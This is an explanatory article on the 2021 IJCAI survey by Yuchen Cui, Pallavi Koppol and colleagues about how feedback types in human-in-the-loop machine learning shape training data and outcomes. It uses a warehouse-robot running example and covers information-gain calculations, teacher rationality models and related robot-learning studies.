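# Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning: the 2021 Survey by Yuchen Cui and Colleagues

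## What the survey asks and how it links teaching to learning

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a machine (the learner) gets its training data by interacting with a person (the teacher). For example, a robot that restocks warehouse shelves needs one model to recognise items and another to handle them, and people supply the data for both. A worker could steer the robot's arm through a good grasp, give the robot's own attempt a thumbs-up, say which of two proposed grasps is better, or step in halfway through an attempt and move the gripper. The worker knows the same things about grasping in every case, but the robot gets different data.

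*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Yuchen Cui, Pallavi Koppol and colleagues, examines how a designer should choose among these forms of feedback, with the warehouse robot as its running example. The paper appeared in August 2021 in the Survey Track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), pages 4382 to 4391. Cui and Koppol contributed equally, and Tesca Fitzgerald was the contact author. The other authors were Henny Admoni, Scott Niekum, Reid Simmons and Aaron Steinfeld. Cui and Niekum worked at the University of Texas at Austin, and the rest worked at Carnegie Mellon University.

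Two earlier papers each addressed half of the question. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put many kinds of feedback into one mathematical framework, but when they compared what a learner gets from each kind, they assumed that people always give the best answer. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured how demanding and how usable different kinds of feedback are for people, but left the learning model out of their analysis. According to Cui and colleagues, nobody had directly studied whether these differences in the teacher's experience affect what the machine learns.

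### The relationship graph

To join the two halves, Cui and colleagues drew a diagram of causes with five nodes, which they call the relationship graph.

The *problem specification* consists of the objectives and constraints of the learning problem. The warehouse robot has to recognise objects at an accuracy above some threshold, even when the lighting changes. It also has to learn from a small set of objects how to grasp ones it has never handled, and it must avoid collisions.

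The *interaction type* is the form in which the learner asks and the teacher answers. Cui and colleagues adopt four types from Koppol's study: Showing, Categorizing, Sorting and Evaluating. These correspond roughly to demonstrating, labelling, ranking and correcting.

*Human performance* means the teacher's ability to give accurate feedback. It depends on the robot's question as well as the teacher's skill. If the robot asks a worker to rank two equally bad grasps, even an expert would do badly, because the choice may be hard and the worker has no way to say what a good grasp would look like.

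*Training data* are the samples the interaction produces, such as object labels, ratings or trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, for instance one complete movement of the arm. The learner may use these samples to copy behaviour directly, or to infer a reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) and then look for behaviour that scores well.

*Learning outcomes* are the measured performance of the trained system, which the designer can hold against the problem specification.

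Four named relationships connect these nodes:

| Relationship | From | To | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback interpretation | Interaction type | Training data | How the learner turns feedback into data |
| User experience | Interaction type | Human performance | How the teacher perceives the learner's queries |
| Teaching quality | Human performance | Training data | How the teacher's experience affects the feedback |
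| Data implication | Training data | Learning outcomes | Which features of the data help or hinder learning |

In the table, a query is whatever the learner presents to the teacher for one piece of feedback. The main claim of the graph is that the interaction type affects the training data both directly and through the teacher.

Suppose a worker teaches the robot to grasp a bottle by steering its arm remotely, and the demonstration is shaky. On the direct route, the shakiness affects learning because the sample is a whole trajectory, and a learner that imitates will treat all of it as behaviour to copy. If the worker had only rated one of the robot's own grasps, the data could not have included the worker's shaky movements. On the route through the teacher, the choice of demonstration may itself have caused the shakiness, because demonstrating requires continuous control of a machine, which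 the worker may have found hard.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a robotics study by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, gives some measurements for this case. It describes an operator whose video feed lags behind the robot. The operator sees an overshoot only after it has happened, waits, and then steers back. The grasp still succeeds, but the pause and the detour stay in the recording. In a simulated reaching task with a 2 cm target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the mean completion time from about 13 seconds to 26. The team also trained policies, the rules by which a robot turns what it senses into movement, on demonstrations with detours. The policies kept about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk, the abrupt changes in acceleration that make a movement look shaky.

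So learning removes some of the tremor but keeps almost all of the detours. Perhaps tremor varies more from one demonstration to the next and so averages out more. Whatever the reason, a designer who keeps every demonstration that ends in a successful grasp will keep the detours too.

### What the data do to the outcome

Data implication is the last step on both routes, and judging it requires knowing which outcome is meant. Cui and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. Training performance is how well the model reproduces the data it learned from. Testing performance is how well it handles new inputs of the same sort, such as new images of items already in the warehouse catalogue. Generalization performance is how well it handles inputs from a significantly different distribution, such as items not yet in the catalogue.

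These can differ. A robot that has learned to repeat the worker's detour exactly has excellent training performance. It will also do well if the designer tests it against further demonstrations by the same worker over the same laggy video link.

That is one example of what Cui and colleagues say about *noise*, the first of three features of data they discuss. Noise here mostly means human error in the feedback, and it often makes measures of training and testing performance misleading. How much harm it does depends on the learning algorithm. A designer can correct for known biases in the labels, or model how unreliable each labeller is.

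*Distribution* covers the diversity, biases and representativeness of the data. If every demonstration shows upright bottles under bright light, the robot has no evidence about bottles lying down in the dark. Cui and colleagues also warn that when a whole research community uses the same benchmarks, its models can end up fitted to the test data as well as the training data.

*Quantity* is the number of samples. A model trained on a small dataset is more likely to overfit, which means it learns accidents of its examples instead of the general pattern. Cui and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of deep networks on vision tasks grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling brings roughly the same gain. The amount of data needed depends on the task and the objectives.

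As a checklist this is sensible, but the three features are not independent, and later work on robots has made that plain. Cui returned to the subject in 2023. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, define the quality of a set of demonstrations by what happens after training:

quality = −D(ρ_learner, ρ_teacher)

Here ρ is the distribution of states visited when the learner or the teacher is in control, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. Data are good to the extent that the trained robot stays in the states its teacher visited. Under this definition, quality depends on the demonstrator, the size of the dataset and the learning algorithm, so the recordings alone are not enough to judge it.

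Belkhale and colleagues also prove an upper bound on one version of this distance. The bound weights a mismatch between the learner's and the teacher's actions at step t of an H-step movement in proportion to H − t, counting steps from zero. In a ten-step grasp, a mismatch at the first step weighs ten times as much as one at the last. An early error can take the arm somewhere the teacher never went, where the learner has no demonstration to follow. Their experiments also provide evidence against the common rule of thumb that a demonstrator should cover as many different states as possible. Greater variety of states was not always associated with success, and in several human datasets, less consistent actions were often associated with worse policies.

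The effect of quantity is just as hard to separate from other properties of the data. *FOMI* (2026), a study of a force-feedback interface for teaching robots, compares demonstrations that people record without a robot with demonstrations they give by controlling the robot remotely. With 25, 50 and 100 robot-free demonstrations per task, average success rose from 42.0% to 59.1% to 78.4%. But 25 remote-control demonstrations gave 70.5%, possibly because they came from the same robot that later did the tasks, which is a matter of distribution. They were slower to collect, at 8.4 per ten minutes against 17.8. Even so, half an hour yields about 25 remote-control demonstrations or 53 robot-free ones, and on these figures the remote-control ones lead to higher success.

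The simulation experiments in *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) tested three learning methods on five manipulation tasks. For many combinations of method and task, success did not rise steadily with the number of demonstrations, and in some cases it fell. The logarithmic rule from image recognition is therefore a poor guide to how many times a worker should demonstrate a single grasp.

### Two places where social bias can enter

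One of the open problems Cui and colleagues list is how social biases get into training data. They suggest that the two routes in the graph may offer a new perspective on it.

An interface affects learning partly through who can use it to teach. If it is not accessible to everyone, the dataset may leave out whole groups of people or include only inaccurate feedback from them. For example, if the warehouse robot takes demonstrations through a controller that needs two steady hands, workers with a tremor may give up, and the data will lack their way of doing the job. Others may persist, but their demonstrations will look like noise. A designer who filters out noisy demonstrations would then exclude these workers too, without having looked at who the teachers were.

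Bias can also enter on the direct route, where the learner interprets the feedback. If the robot takes silence as approval, it will misread any worker who is reluctant to interrupt a machine, and that reluctance may well differ between new and senior staff, or between cultures. The designer would have to change what the robot infers from silence. A better controller would not help, because the worker has no trouble using the interface.

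The distinction is useful because the two faults need different fixes. But Cui and colleagues only suggest it, and they cite no study that traces a social bias to either fault.

### What the graph leaves out

In their introduction, Cui and colleagues describe a loop. The learner's behavior when it queries the teacher may change how the teacher answers, the answer changes the data, and the data change how the learner behaves next time. But the four relationships they name all run from interaction type to outcome, and none leads from the learner's performance back to the teacher.

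In an experiment from *I3L* (2026), three operators of varying experience taught a robot arm to hang mugs, and took over when it needed correcting. Each collected 25 episodes in each of three rounds, and the robot's policy improved between rounds. The operators' cumulative share of intervention fell from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9%, and from 16.4% to 14.7%. The people and the interaction type stayed the same, but the data they produced changed. Some of the fall may reflect operators getting used to the robot, which would also be an effect of the learner's behaviour on the teacher. The survey's graph omits the learner's effect on the teacher, but one can add it by reading the graph as a single round of teaching and letting the outcome of each round affect human performance in the next.

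The graph also has no node for the physical interface. Cui and colleagues accept that domain and interface affect both the teacher and the outcome, but they deliberately compare interaction types only at the level of the algorithm, so that the analysis can apply in any domain. The interface can make a considerable difference, though. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. All of them gave demonstrations, so the interaction type stayed the same and only the picture of the hand varied. Novices who saw its real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 trials. Novices who saw it as a set of points, with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, succeeded in 441 of 600 and reported a lower workload.

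Yamaguchi and colleagues trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy observed the scene as a dense cloud of points, the demonstrations from the highlighted view gave the worst result of the three novice groups, with 46.3% success within 400 steps. When the policy observed the same sparse points that the operators had seen, together with two points on the mug, those demonstrations gave the best result, 57.3%. The ranking is fragile, because the lead over the next group was one percentage point and each group had only six people. The 11-point gain is more reliable, since it appeared in all five repetitions with different samples of the demonstrations. The value of a teacher's good performance therefore depends on how the learner takes in the data, and a designer cannot score the two routes separately and add up the results.

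The graph also doesn't show how large any of its relationships are. Suppose the warehouse can spare one worker for an hour. With the graph, the designer knows to ask how the robot will interpret that worker's feedback, how hard the worker will find it to give, and what noise, gaps and volume to expect in the data. But choosing between 20 demonstrations and 200 ratings for that hour requires knowing how large these effects are. Of the four relationships, Cui and colleagues give a formula only for feedback interpretation. It measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

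## The four ways of teaching and what the learner infers from each

Koppol and colleagues arrived at the four interaction types by grouping existing methods of learning from people by what the teacher has to do. In the survey, Cui, Koppol and their co-authors illustrated the types with a robot learning where to put new items on a shelf.

In *Showing*, the worker supplies the behaviour, for example by steering the arm to the right place. In *Categorizing*, the worker picks a label from a fixed set, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down after the robot shelves a box. In *Sorting*, the robot suggests several places for the box and the worker puts them in order. In *Evaluating*, the worker responds to parts of what the robot does, for example by adjusting a grip that looks unstable. A thumbs up is an evaluation in ordinary English, but here it counts as Categorizing because it is one label for the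 whole attempt.

Four features define the scheme. *Query size* is the number of robot actions the teacher must look at. *Response size* is the number of actions the teacher gives back. *Intervention options* are the number of ways the teacher can choose which steps to respond to. The *response choice space* is the number of different answers the teacher can give. In the table, T is the number of steps in one movement, k the number of actions possible at each step, L the number of labels, and N the number of movements to rank.

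| Feedback | Type | Query size | Response size | Intervention options | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Showing | 0 | T | 0 | k^T |
| Label | Categorizing | T | 1 | 0 | L |
| Reward or punishment | Categorizing | T | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Preference | Sorting | 2 × T | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ranking | Sorting | N × T | N | 0 | N! |
| Correction | Evaluating | T | 0 to T | 2^T | k^i, if i steps change |
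| Critique | Evaluating | T | 0 to T | 2^T | 2^T |

If a movement has ten steps with four possible actions at each, the worker can give about a million different demonstrations, 1,024 critiques, 24 rankings of four movements, or two ratings. A correction to three particular steps has 64 possible answers, but if the worker may change any number of steps, a correction can turn the robot's attempt into any of the million movements. Preferences and thumbs-up ratings both have two possible answers, but a preference requires the worker to watch two movements.

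Showing offers infinitely many answers, but this doesn't guarantee that the best one is among them, though Cui, Koppol and colleagues argue that it does. If the controller cannot turn the gripper's wrist, the worker can still make infinitely many movements, and all of them may be wrong. The limit is easier to see in Sorting, because the robot picks the options.

### From an answer to training data

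What a robot learns from a person's answer depends on what its designer assumes about that person. In the survey, "choice implication" means what the learner concludes from both the answer the person gives and the ones they don't.

A demonstration is usually assumed to show the best behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, looking for one under which the demonstrated movement scores at least as high as every alternative. The inference therefore also uses the million or so movements that the worker did not make.

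A simpler way to learn from ratings is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework described in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009). A TAMER learner fits a model that predicts the person's rating and uses the prediction as its reward function. This works if ratings refer to what the robot has just done, which they often don't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found that people also use the reward signal to guide what the learner does next. A worker might give a thumbs-up as encouragement when the arm turns towards the right shelf, and the robot would attribute the rating to whatever it did a moment earlier. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed their simulated robot to take guidance into account, several measures of learning improved significantly.

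Ratings also depend on what the teacher expected. A clumsy placement may get a thumbs-up on the robot's first day and a thumbs-down a week later, and these ratings contradict each other if the learner treats them as scores for the placement itself. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a reward as a sign that the movement was better than the one the teacher had in mind, and a punishment as a sign that it was worse.

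One way round this is to read a rating as a comment on the choice of action, whatever the value of the result. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested this with 26 people who watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one button for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner assumes that each press is right with probability C. If an action in a given situation has Δ more approvals than criticisms, the probability that it is a good action is

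P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The team set C to 0.7, so one net approval gives 70%, two give 84%, three give 93%, and one net criticism gives 30%. The learner combines this figure with what it finds out by playing.

Cederborg and colleagues found that a learner scored higher with human feedback than with feedback from a simulated expert, the opposite of what they had expected. On two boards, it averaged 462 and 413 points with human feedback, 444 and 372 with the expert's, and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The expert had one winning strategy and criticised departures from it, including moves that would also have won, whereas people could approve of several good strategies. A robot makes the same mistake as this expert when it treats a single demonstration as the only correct movement.

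From a preference the learner gets only an order. In a common model, which Jeon and colleagues also use, the probability that the teacher prefers movement A to movement B is, in its simplest form,

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the reward function. Training adjusts r until it makes the teacher's actual choices likely. If A scores one point more than B, the teacher should choose A about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, so the learner cannot tell from this answer whether either movement is any good. It doesn't learn how strongly the teacher felt, either. Cui, Koppol and colleagues therefore suggest that it may help to let teachers answer "equal", since a forced choice between two equally good grasps would enter the data as a real preference.

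This weakness can also be useful. Because neither option has to be optimal, a learner can end up better than its teacher, as Daniel Brown and colleagues showed in 2019. Suppose a worker ranks three attempts in which the robot tilts a bottle by 30, 20 and 10 degrees, and puts the smallest tilt first. The robot may infer that less tilt is better and try not tilting the bottle at all, though nobody has shown it how. This works only if the trend continues. If the worker had ranked faster attempts higher, a robot that followed the trend might move fast enough to break bottles.

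When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, it is hard to decide how much the robot should infer from the push. Suppose a worker lifts the arm by ten centimetres halfway through a movement. In one interpretation that Jeon and colleagues describe, the robot bends its planned path smoothly through the new point, keeps the start and end fixed, and assumes the push was the best one the worker could have given. In a weaker interpretation, the robot assumes only that the new path is better than the old one. The weaker interpretation seems safer to me for hurried pushes, because a worker who grabs the arm to prevent a collision is hardly thinking about the ideal path.

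*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), co-written by Tesca Fitzgerald, who also co-wrote the 2021 survey, builds on the weaker reading. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Each correction yields comparisons between the new path and the one it replaced, and a model trained on these comparisons infers the person's goal. When Wang compared whole paths, the model's estimate of the goal had an average error of 0.703, where zero is perfect. Comparing the paths at 30 matched points cut the error to 0.073, perhaps because averaging over a whole path hides where the two differ.

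Wang also used the timing of people's interventions, assuming that the robot's behaviour gets a little worse at every step until someone intervenes. Models trained on this assumption predicted the time of the next intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the matched-point comparisons. Wang has not yet tested whether a robot that learns this way behaves better.

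Critiques are the other form of Evaluating, and Cui had worked on them before the survey. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018), a simulated learner proposed a path, and the teacher cut it into good and bad stretches. The learner treated every action in a good stretch as optimal and every action in a bad stretch as suboptimal. On a grid of 64 squares, the teacher made an average of two cuts in an eight-step path, which gave the learner eight labelled actions.

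Cui and Niekum compared this with a method that asks for the right action where the learner is least certain. In the hardest version of the grid task, that method learned faster per round, because knowing the right action is usually more useful than knowing that one of four is wrong. Critiques slowly caught up, and they did better per unit of the teacher's effort. But this result assumes that one cut takes as much effort as one demonstrated action, and the teacher was a program that always knew the best action. It is doubtful that people find cutting that easy, given how demanding Evaluating was in the user study by Koppol and colleagues.

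### Implicit signals and silence

While a worker answers the robot's question, the worker's face, gaze and gestures may reveal additional information. Cui, Koppol and colleagues treat these implicit signals as extra information that can accompany any of the four types, rather than as a fifth type. Jeon and colleagues use "implicit" differently, for a set of options that nobody lays out for the teacher. In their sense, a demonstration is an implicit choice, even though the worker gives it on purpose.

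The year before the survey, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied facial expressions in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care, but nobody asked them to teach it. The team trained a neural network to predict from a viewer's face and head movements which of the three events had just happened.

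On recordings held back from training, the network ranked the three events by value significantly better than chance. The task is hard, and when six of the authors tried a similar one by eye, only one clearly beat chance. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi did better than a random driver in nine sessions. The team also adapted the network to a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. Its ranking of eight arm movements, averaged over viewers, had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. However, these viewers sat in an isolated room and watched closely, while a warehouse worker's frown may have nothing to do with the robot.

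The experiment also does not quite fit how the survey treats implicit signals. The viewers received no query and gave no answer, so their expressions did not accompany any of the four types.

Silence is harder to interpret than a frown. The teachers in the Pac-Man study were silent about 30% of the time. After a round with no instructions about silence, Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Feedback from the "could be better" group was about as useful as before, with average scores of 459 and 410. Feedback from the "no mistake" group gave average scores of only 447 and 371. They had been told to press the approval button only when sure that an action was the best one, so they probably left out many approvals, and the learner loses that information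 unless it treats silence as feedback.

Citing the same study, Cui, Koppol and colleagues note that reading silence as approval may speed up learning. They add that what silence implies, and how strongly, probably depends on the domain. Someone who ignores a web link, for example, is silent without necessarily approving of it. In the warehouse, silence from a worker with a hand on the stop button is better evidence of approval than silence from one stacking boxes with their back turned. The meaning of silence may even change within one movement, because under Wang's assumption, behaviour gets steadily worse during the silence just before a correction.

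### Cases on the boundary

The survey places spoken advice under Showing and defines it as telling the robot what it should or should not do in a particular state. "Move left now" fits this category well because it specifies one action, as a demonstration does. "Don't move left" fits less well because it rules out one action and leaves three. General advice such as "keep glass away from the edge" hardly fits at all, because it covers many movements and the robot has to work out which ones. Jeon and colleagues point out that reading such advice literally can go wrong. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have said so.

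If the robot holds up four boxes and the worker points to the one that belongs on the shelf, this counts as Categorizing, although it looks like a preference. The classification is reasonable given the number of possible answers, since there are only four, whereas four boxes can be ranked in 24 ways. But the number of answers doesn't determine what the robot should infer. A label would mean that the other three boxes are wrong, while a preference would mean only that they are less suitable. If the chosen box is identical to another, treating the answer as a label teaches the robot something false about the other one.

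Koppol and colleagues treat an emergency stop as a special case of a critique, with one acceptable stretch followed by one unacceptable stretch. In a ten-step movement, that leaves 11 possible answers, including no stop at all, instead of the 1,024 possible when each step can be marked good or bad. Jeon and colleagues treat the stop as a choice between carrying on as planned and standing still from that point on. If the worker hits the button half a second late, the critique reading marks that half-second as good behaviour. Under Jeon and colleagues' reading, the robot learns nothing about the half-second because both movements include it. They add that if the worker could have corrected the robot but stopped it instead, that choice is informative too.

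### A scheme with six types

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, classify feedback by its content. Three of their six types are absolute, and each has a relative counterpart:

| | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Rating: a score, here from 1 to 10, for a stretch of behaviour | Comparison: which of two stretches is better, or whether they are equal |
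| Instructive | Demonstration: an example of optimal behaviour | Correction: a change that makes a given stretch better |
| Descriptive | Description: a value for a kind of situation and action | Descriptive preference: which of two such kinds is better |

To train on these types, Metz and colleagues fit ratings and descriptions as numbers and turn the others into pairs in which one option is better. They treat a correction as better than the stretch it replaces, and a demonstration as better than random behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is better than every possible movement.

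The descriptive row is a separate category for general advice. "Holding a bottle by the cap is bad" rates a kind of action, and the worker can say it without referring to any particular movement. In the team's simulations, however, a description is the average of a cluster of similar situations and actions, together with its average reward, so nobody had to interpret a sentence. The scheme has no separate type for critiques, though a designer could approximate them by asking for ratings of very short stretches. Metz and colleagues also leave out implicit feedback, reasoning that a learner eventually has to reduce it to an explicit reward signal.

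The scheme by Koppol and colleagues is more useful for planning a worker's hour, because its features describe how much the worker has to watch and supply. Its weakness is that it groups critiques with corrections, although only corrections specify what the robot should do instead. The six types are more useful for writing the training code. When a worker points at one of four boxes, the programmer has to decide whether to treat the answer as a set of scores or a set of comparisons, which determines what the robot learns about the identical box next to the chosen one.

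## How much information one answer gives the learner

Once a programmer has decided what each possible answer means, it is possible to calculate how much the robot should expect to learn by asking. Cui, Koppol and colleagues use information gain for this, which is the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty after one answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the probability that the learner gives to each possibility, its entropy in bits is

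H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a robot assigns equal probability to each of four shelves where a box could belong, the distribution has an entropy of 2 bits. If it assigns 90% to one shelf and divides the rest evenly among the other three, the entropy is 0.63 bits. If it assigns 100% to one shelf, the entropy is zero.

The survey's formula for the gain of interaction type i is

gain of i = H(ω) − min over q of E[H(ω | c)]

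Here ω is what the learner is estimating (in general, the weights of its model), q is a query and c is the teacher's answer. The learner averages the entropy that each possible answer to a query would leave. It then picks the query with the lowest average, so the formula compares the types by their most informative queries.

Three parts of the formula depend on the interaction type. The first is the set of queries the robot can choose from. If ten movements are possible from where the robot stands, Showing has one query, a request for a demonstration. Categorizing and Evaluating have ten, one for each movement the robot could propose. Sorting has 45 if the robot offers pairs and 120 if it offers sets of three. A larger set gives the robot a better chance of finding a good question. For the robot that is 90% sure of one shelf, a yes/no question about that shelf gains 0.47 bits, while one about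 any other shelf gains 0.21.

The second part is the choice space, which limits the gain. An answer chosen from m options gives at most log₂ m bits. The maximum is 1 bit for a thumbs up or down, 4.6 bits for a ranking of four movements, 10 bits for a critique of a ten-step movement, and 20 bits for a demonstration of ten steps with four possible actions at each step. How close an answer comes to its maximum depends on the third part, the choice implication, which enters the formula as H(ω | c).

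Cui, Koppol and colleagues also give a second version of the formula, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an answer moves the learner's beliefs. The two versions can give very different results for a single answer. Suppose the robot asks about the shelf it is 90% sure of and the worker says no. Its entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.58 bits, because three equally likely shelves remain. The first version counts this as a loss of information, while the second counts it as a gain of 3.3 bits. But both versions average 0.47 bits if each answer is weighted by the probability the robot gave it beforehand. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) derive this equality in general in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

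### An example with four shelves

The survey has no numerical example, so the one here is not taken from it. A box belongs on one of four shelves, and the robot assigns each the same probability, so it starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The table shows how much information the robot gains from one answer, first from a worwho is always right and then from one who is wrong 10% of the time, with each wrong answer equally likely.

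| What the worker does | Gain with no errors | Gain with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the right shelf | 2 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Picks the better of two shelves, or "neither" | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| Says yes or no to one shelf | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Picks the better of two shelves, with no other option | 0.5 | 0.27 |

A "yes" rating has a probability of one quarter and leaves no uncertainty, while a "no" has a probability of three quarters and leaves 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits. The forced choice gives the least information because half the time neither shelf is right and the worker has to pick at random. Allowing "neither" triples the gain, which is a good argument for the "equal" option that Cui, Koppol and colleagues suggest for preferences.

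The best use of the worker's time depends on how long each answer takes as well as how much information it gives. With no errors, the robot needs an average of 2.25 yes/no ratings, or one demonstration, to find the right shelf. If the worker can give ten ratings in the time one demonstration takes, ratings are clearly the better choice here. With a hundred shelves, though, the robot would need about 50 ratings but still only one demonstration.

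Now suppose the arm is hard to steer, and 40% of demonstrations end at one of the three wrong shelves, each equally often. A demonstration then gives the learner only 0.395 bits, slightly less than a rating with 10% errors. At 35% errors, the demonstration would again give more than the rating. But a designer who assumed perfect answers would have expected a demonstration to give more than twice as much information as a rating.

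### Models of the teacher

Cui, Koppol and colleagues list how to model teachers as an open problem. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people are not rational decision makers, yet many learning methods assume a teacher who is either rational or "noisily rational", meaning the teacher is more likely to choose better options but sometimes makes mistakes. These methods also use the same model of the teacher for every type of interaction.

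Jeon and colleagues provide the standard version of the noisy model. The probability that a teacher gives answer c is proportional to

e^(β · r(c))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the answer stands for, and β is the rationality parameter. With two options and β = 1, this is the earlier formula for preferences. A teacher with β = 0 picks at random, and as β grows, mistakes disappear. Jeon and colleagues justify the model by imagining a teacher who settles for answers that fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, theirs is the one that assumes the least about the teacher beyond it. Metz and colleagues later described their six types of feedback in the same framework.

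The framework allows a different β for each type. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles in which the learner had to work out how much the teacher valued each of four colours. They first gave a simulated teacher four known sets of values, collected five answers for each, and fitted β to those answers. The learner then used the fitted β to infer unknown values from five more answers. It did about as well as a learner that knew the true β. A learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse when the teacher was less reliable than β = 1 implies.

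The opposite mistake, assuming a teacher is less reliable than they are, did little harm. The shelf example helps explain the difference. If the robot treats the worker who errs 40% of the time as perfect, a wrong demonstration makes it give the right shelf a probability of zero, which no later answer can raise. If it treats a perfect worker as error-prone, it still comes to favour the right shelf, but with less confidence. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who cannot estimate β well to guess low. In their grid, guessing low made the estimated values less accurate, but the learner's behaviour was about as good. Entropy also counts some uncertainty that has no effect on what the robot does.

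Real mistakes can be systematic as well as random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated teachers with systematic biases. When teachers were short-sighted and also paid too much attention to extreme events, fitting β cut the learner's regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is no better than random. A learner with an exact model of the biases reached 0.05. Fitting β did not help with teachers who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, because β is a single measure of reliability and can't describe errors that all go in the same direction.

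Their most surprising result was that, when teachers had the *same* β for every type, demonstrations were the most informative at high values of β but comparisons were at low values. Part of the reason is that the same β produces more errors when there are more options. If the right shelf is worth one point more than the others and β = 1, the worker picks it 73% of the time out of two shelves but only 48% of the time out of four. This doesn't reverse the ranking in the shelf example, where the demonstration would still gain 0.17 bits and the forced choice 0.08. The reversal also requires many possible demonstrations that reveal little about what the teacher wants. A careless demonstrator will often give one of these, while a learner that asks for a comparison can leave them out.

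Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of values. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, made no difference with comparisons, and helped most when the learner could choose between the two. This is weak support, because the group was small and the researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult with slippery controls. The designer also has to know what the teacher is aiming for during calibration. This is easy for shelves, because the designer can tell the worker where ten boxes belong and count how many end up there. It would be much harder for something like how carefully to handle glass, because the robot is supposed to learn the worker's own judgement.

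### When the best answer is not available

Besides a good model of the teacher's mistakes, the robot needs to know which answers the teacher could have given. Showing allows infinitely many answers, but they may not include the best one. For instance, if lifting a wide box takes two arms, a worker who steers a single robot arm can give only poor demonstrations.

The robot also learns from the answers the worker did not give. If it assumes that the worker could have used both arms, it will conclude that the worker prefers to lift wide boxes with one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody lists the options, the designer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function.

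A robot that accounts for the limits of its interface avoids the false conclusion but learns less. Suppose the controller can't reach the fourth shelf, and a worker who wants the box there picks one of the other three at random. After a demonstration that ends at the first shelf, the robot should assign 75% probability to that shelf and 25% to the fourth. The demonstration then provides 1.19 bits of information instead of 2. A yes/no question about the fourth shelf would then identify the shelf the worker wants, although a rating is in theory the less informative type of feedback.

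### Combining types

Cui, Koppol and colleagues suspect that a task may have no single best type, and that the best solution may be a combination. They call this another open problem.

Jeon and colleagues had already proposed a method in which the learner multiplies, for each reward function, the probabilities of all the answers it has received, whatever their type. Before each new query, it picks the type with the highest expected gain. In their simulation, a learner could ask for demonstrations or comparisons on 25 × 25 grids, and the teacher never made a mistake. Demonstrations were better at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. The test was slightly uneven because it used the average result for a demonstration and the worst result for a comparison.

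Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the type of an answer carries no information, which is reasonable when the robot picks the type but not when the worker does. Jeon and colleagues simulated a teacher who could either correct a robot or switch it off, and a robot that took the unused option into account learned more. However, if the teacher had picked between the two at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative did considerably worse. This is the same mistake as overestimating β, but it concerns the choice of answer type instead of the answer itself.

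Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, turned the survey's formula into a working algorithm. Three of the survey's other authors, Admoni, Simmons and Fitzgerald herself, worked on it as well as Koppol. INQUIRE learns a reward function that is a weighted sum of features, and it represents its uncertainty as a collection of sampled guesses at the weights. Each round has five steps:

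1. From its current situation, the robot samples a set of random movements and calculates how good each one would be under each guess.
2. It translates every possible answer into movements the teacher accepts and movements the teacher rejects. A demonstration accepts one movement and rejects all the others. A preference accepts one and rejects one, and so does a correction. A thumbs-up accepts the proposed movement over all the others, and a thumbs-down does the reverse.
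3. Because all four types now have the same form, the robot can use the same scores to calculate the gain of every query and find the best one for each type.
4. It divides each of these gains by the logarithm of the type's cost and asks the query with the highest result.
5. It adds the answer to all the earlier ones and adjusts its guesses to fit them.

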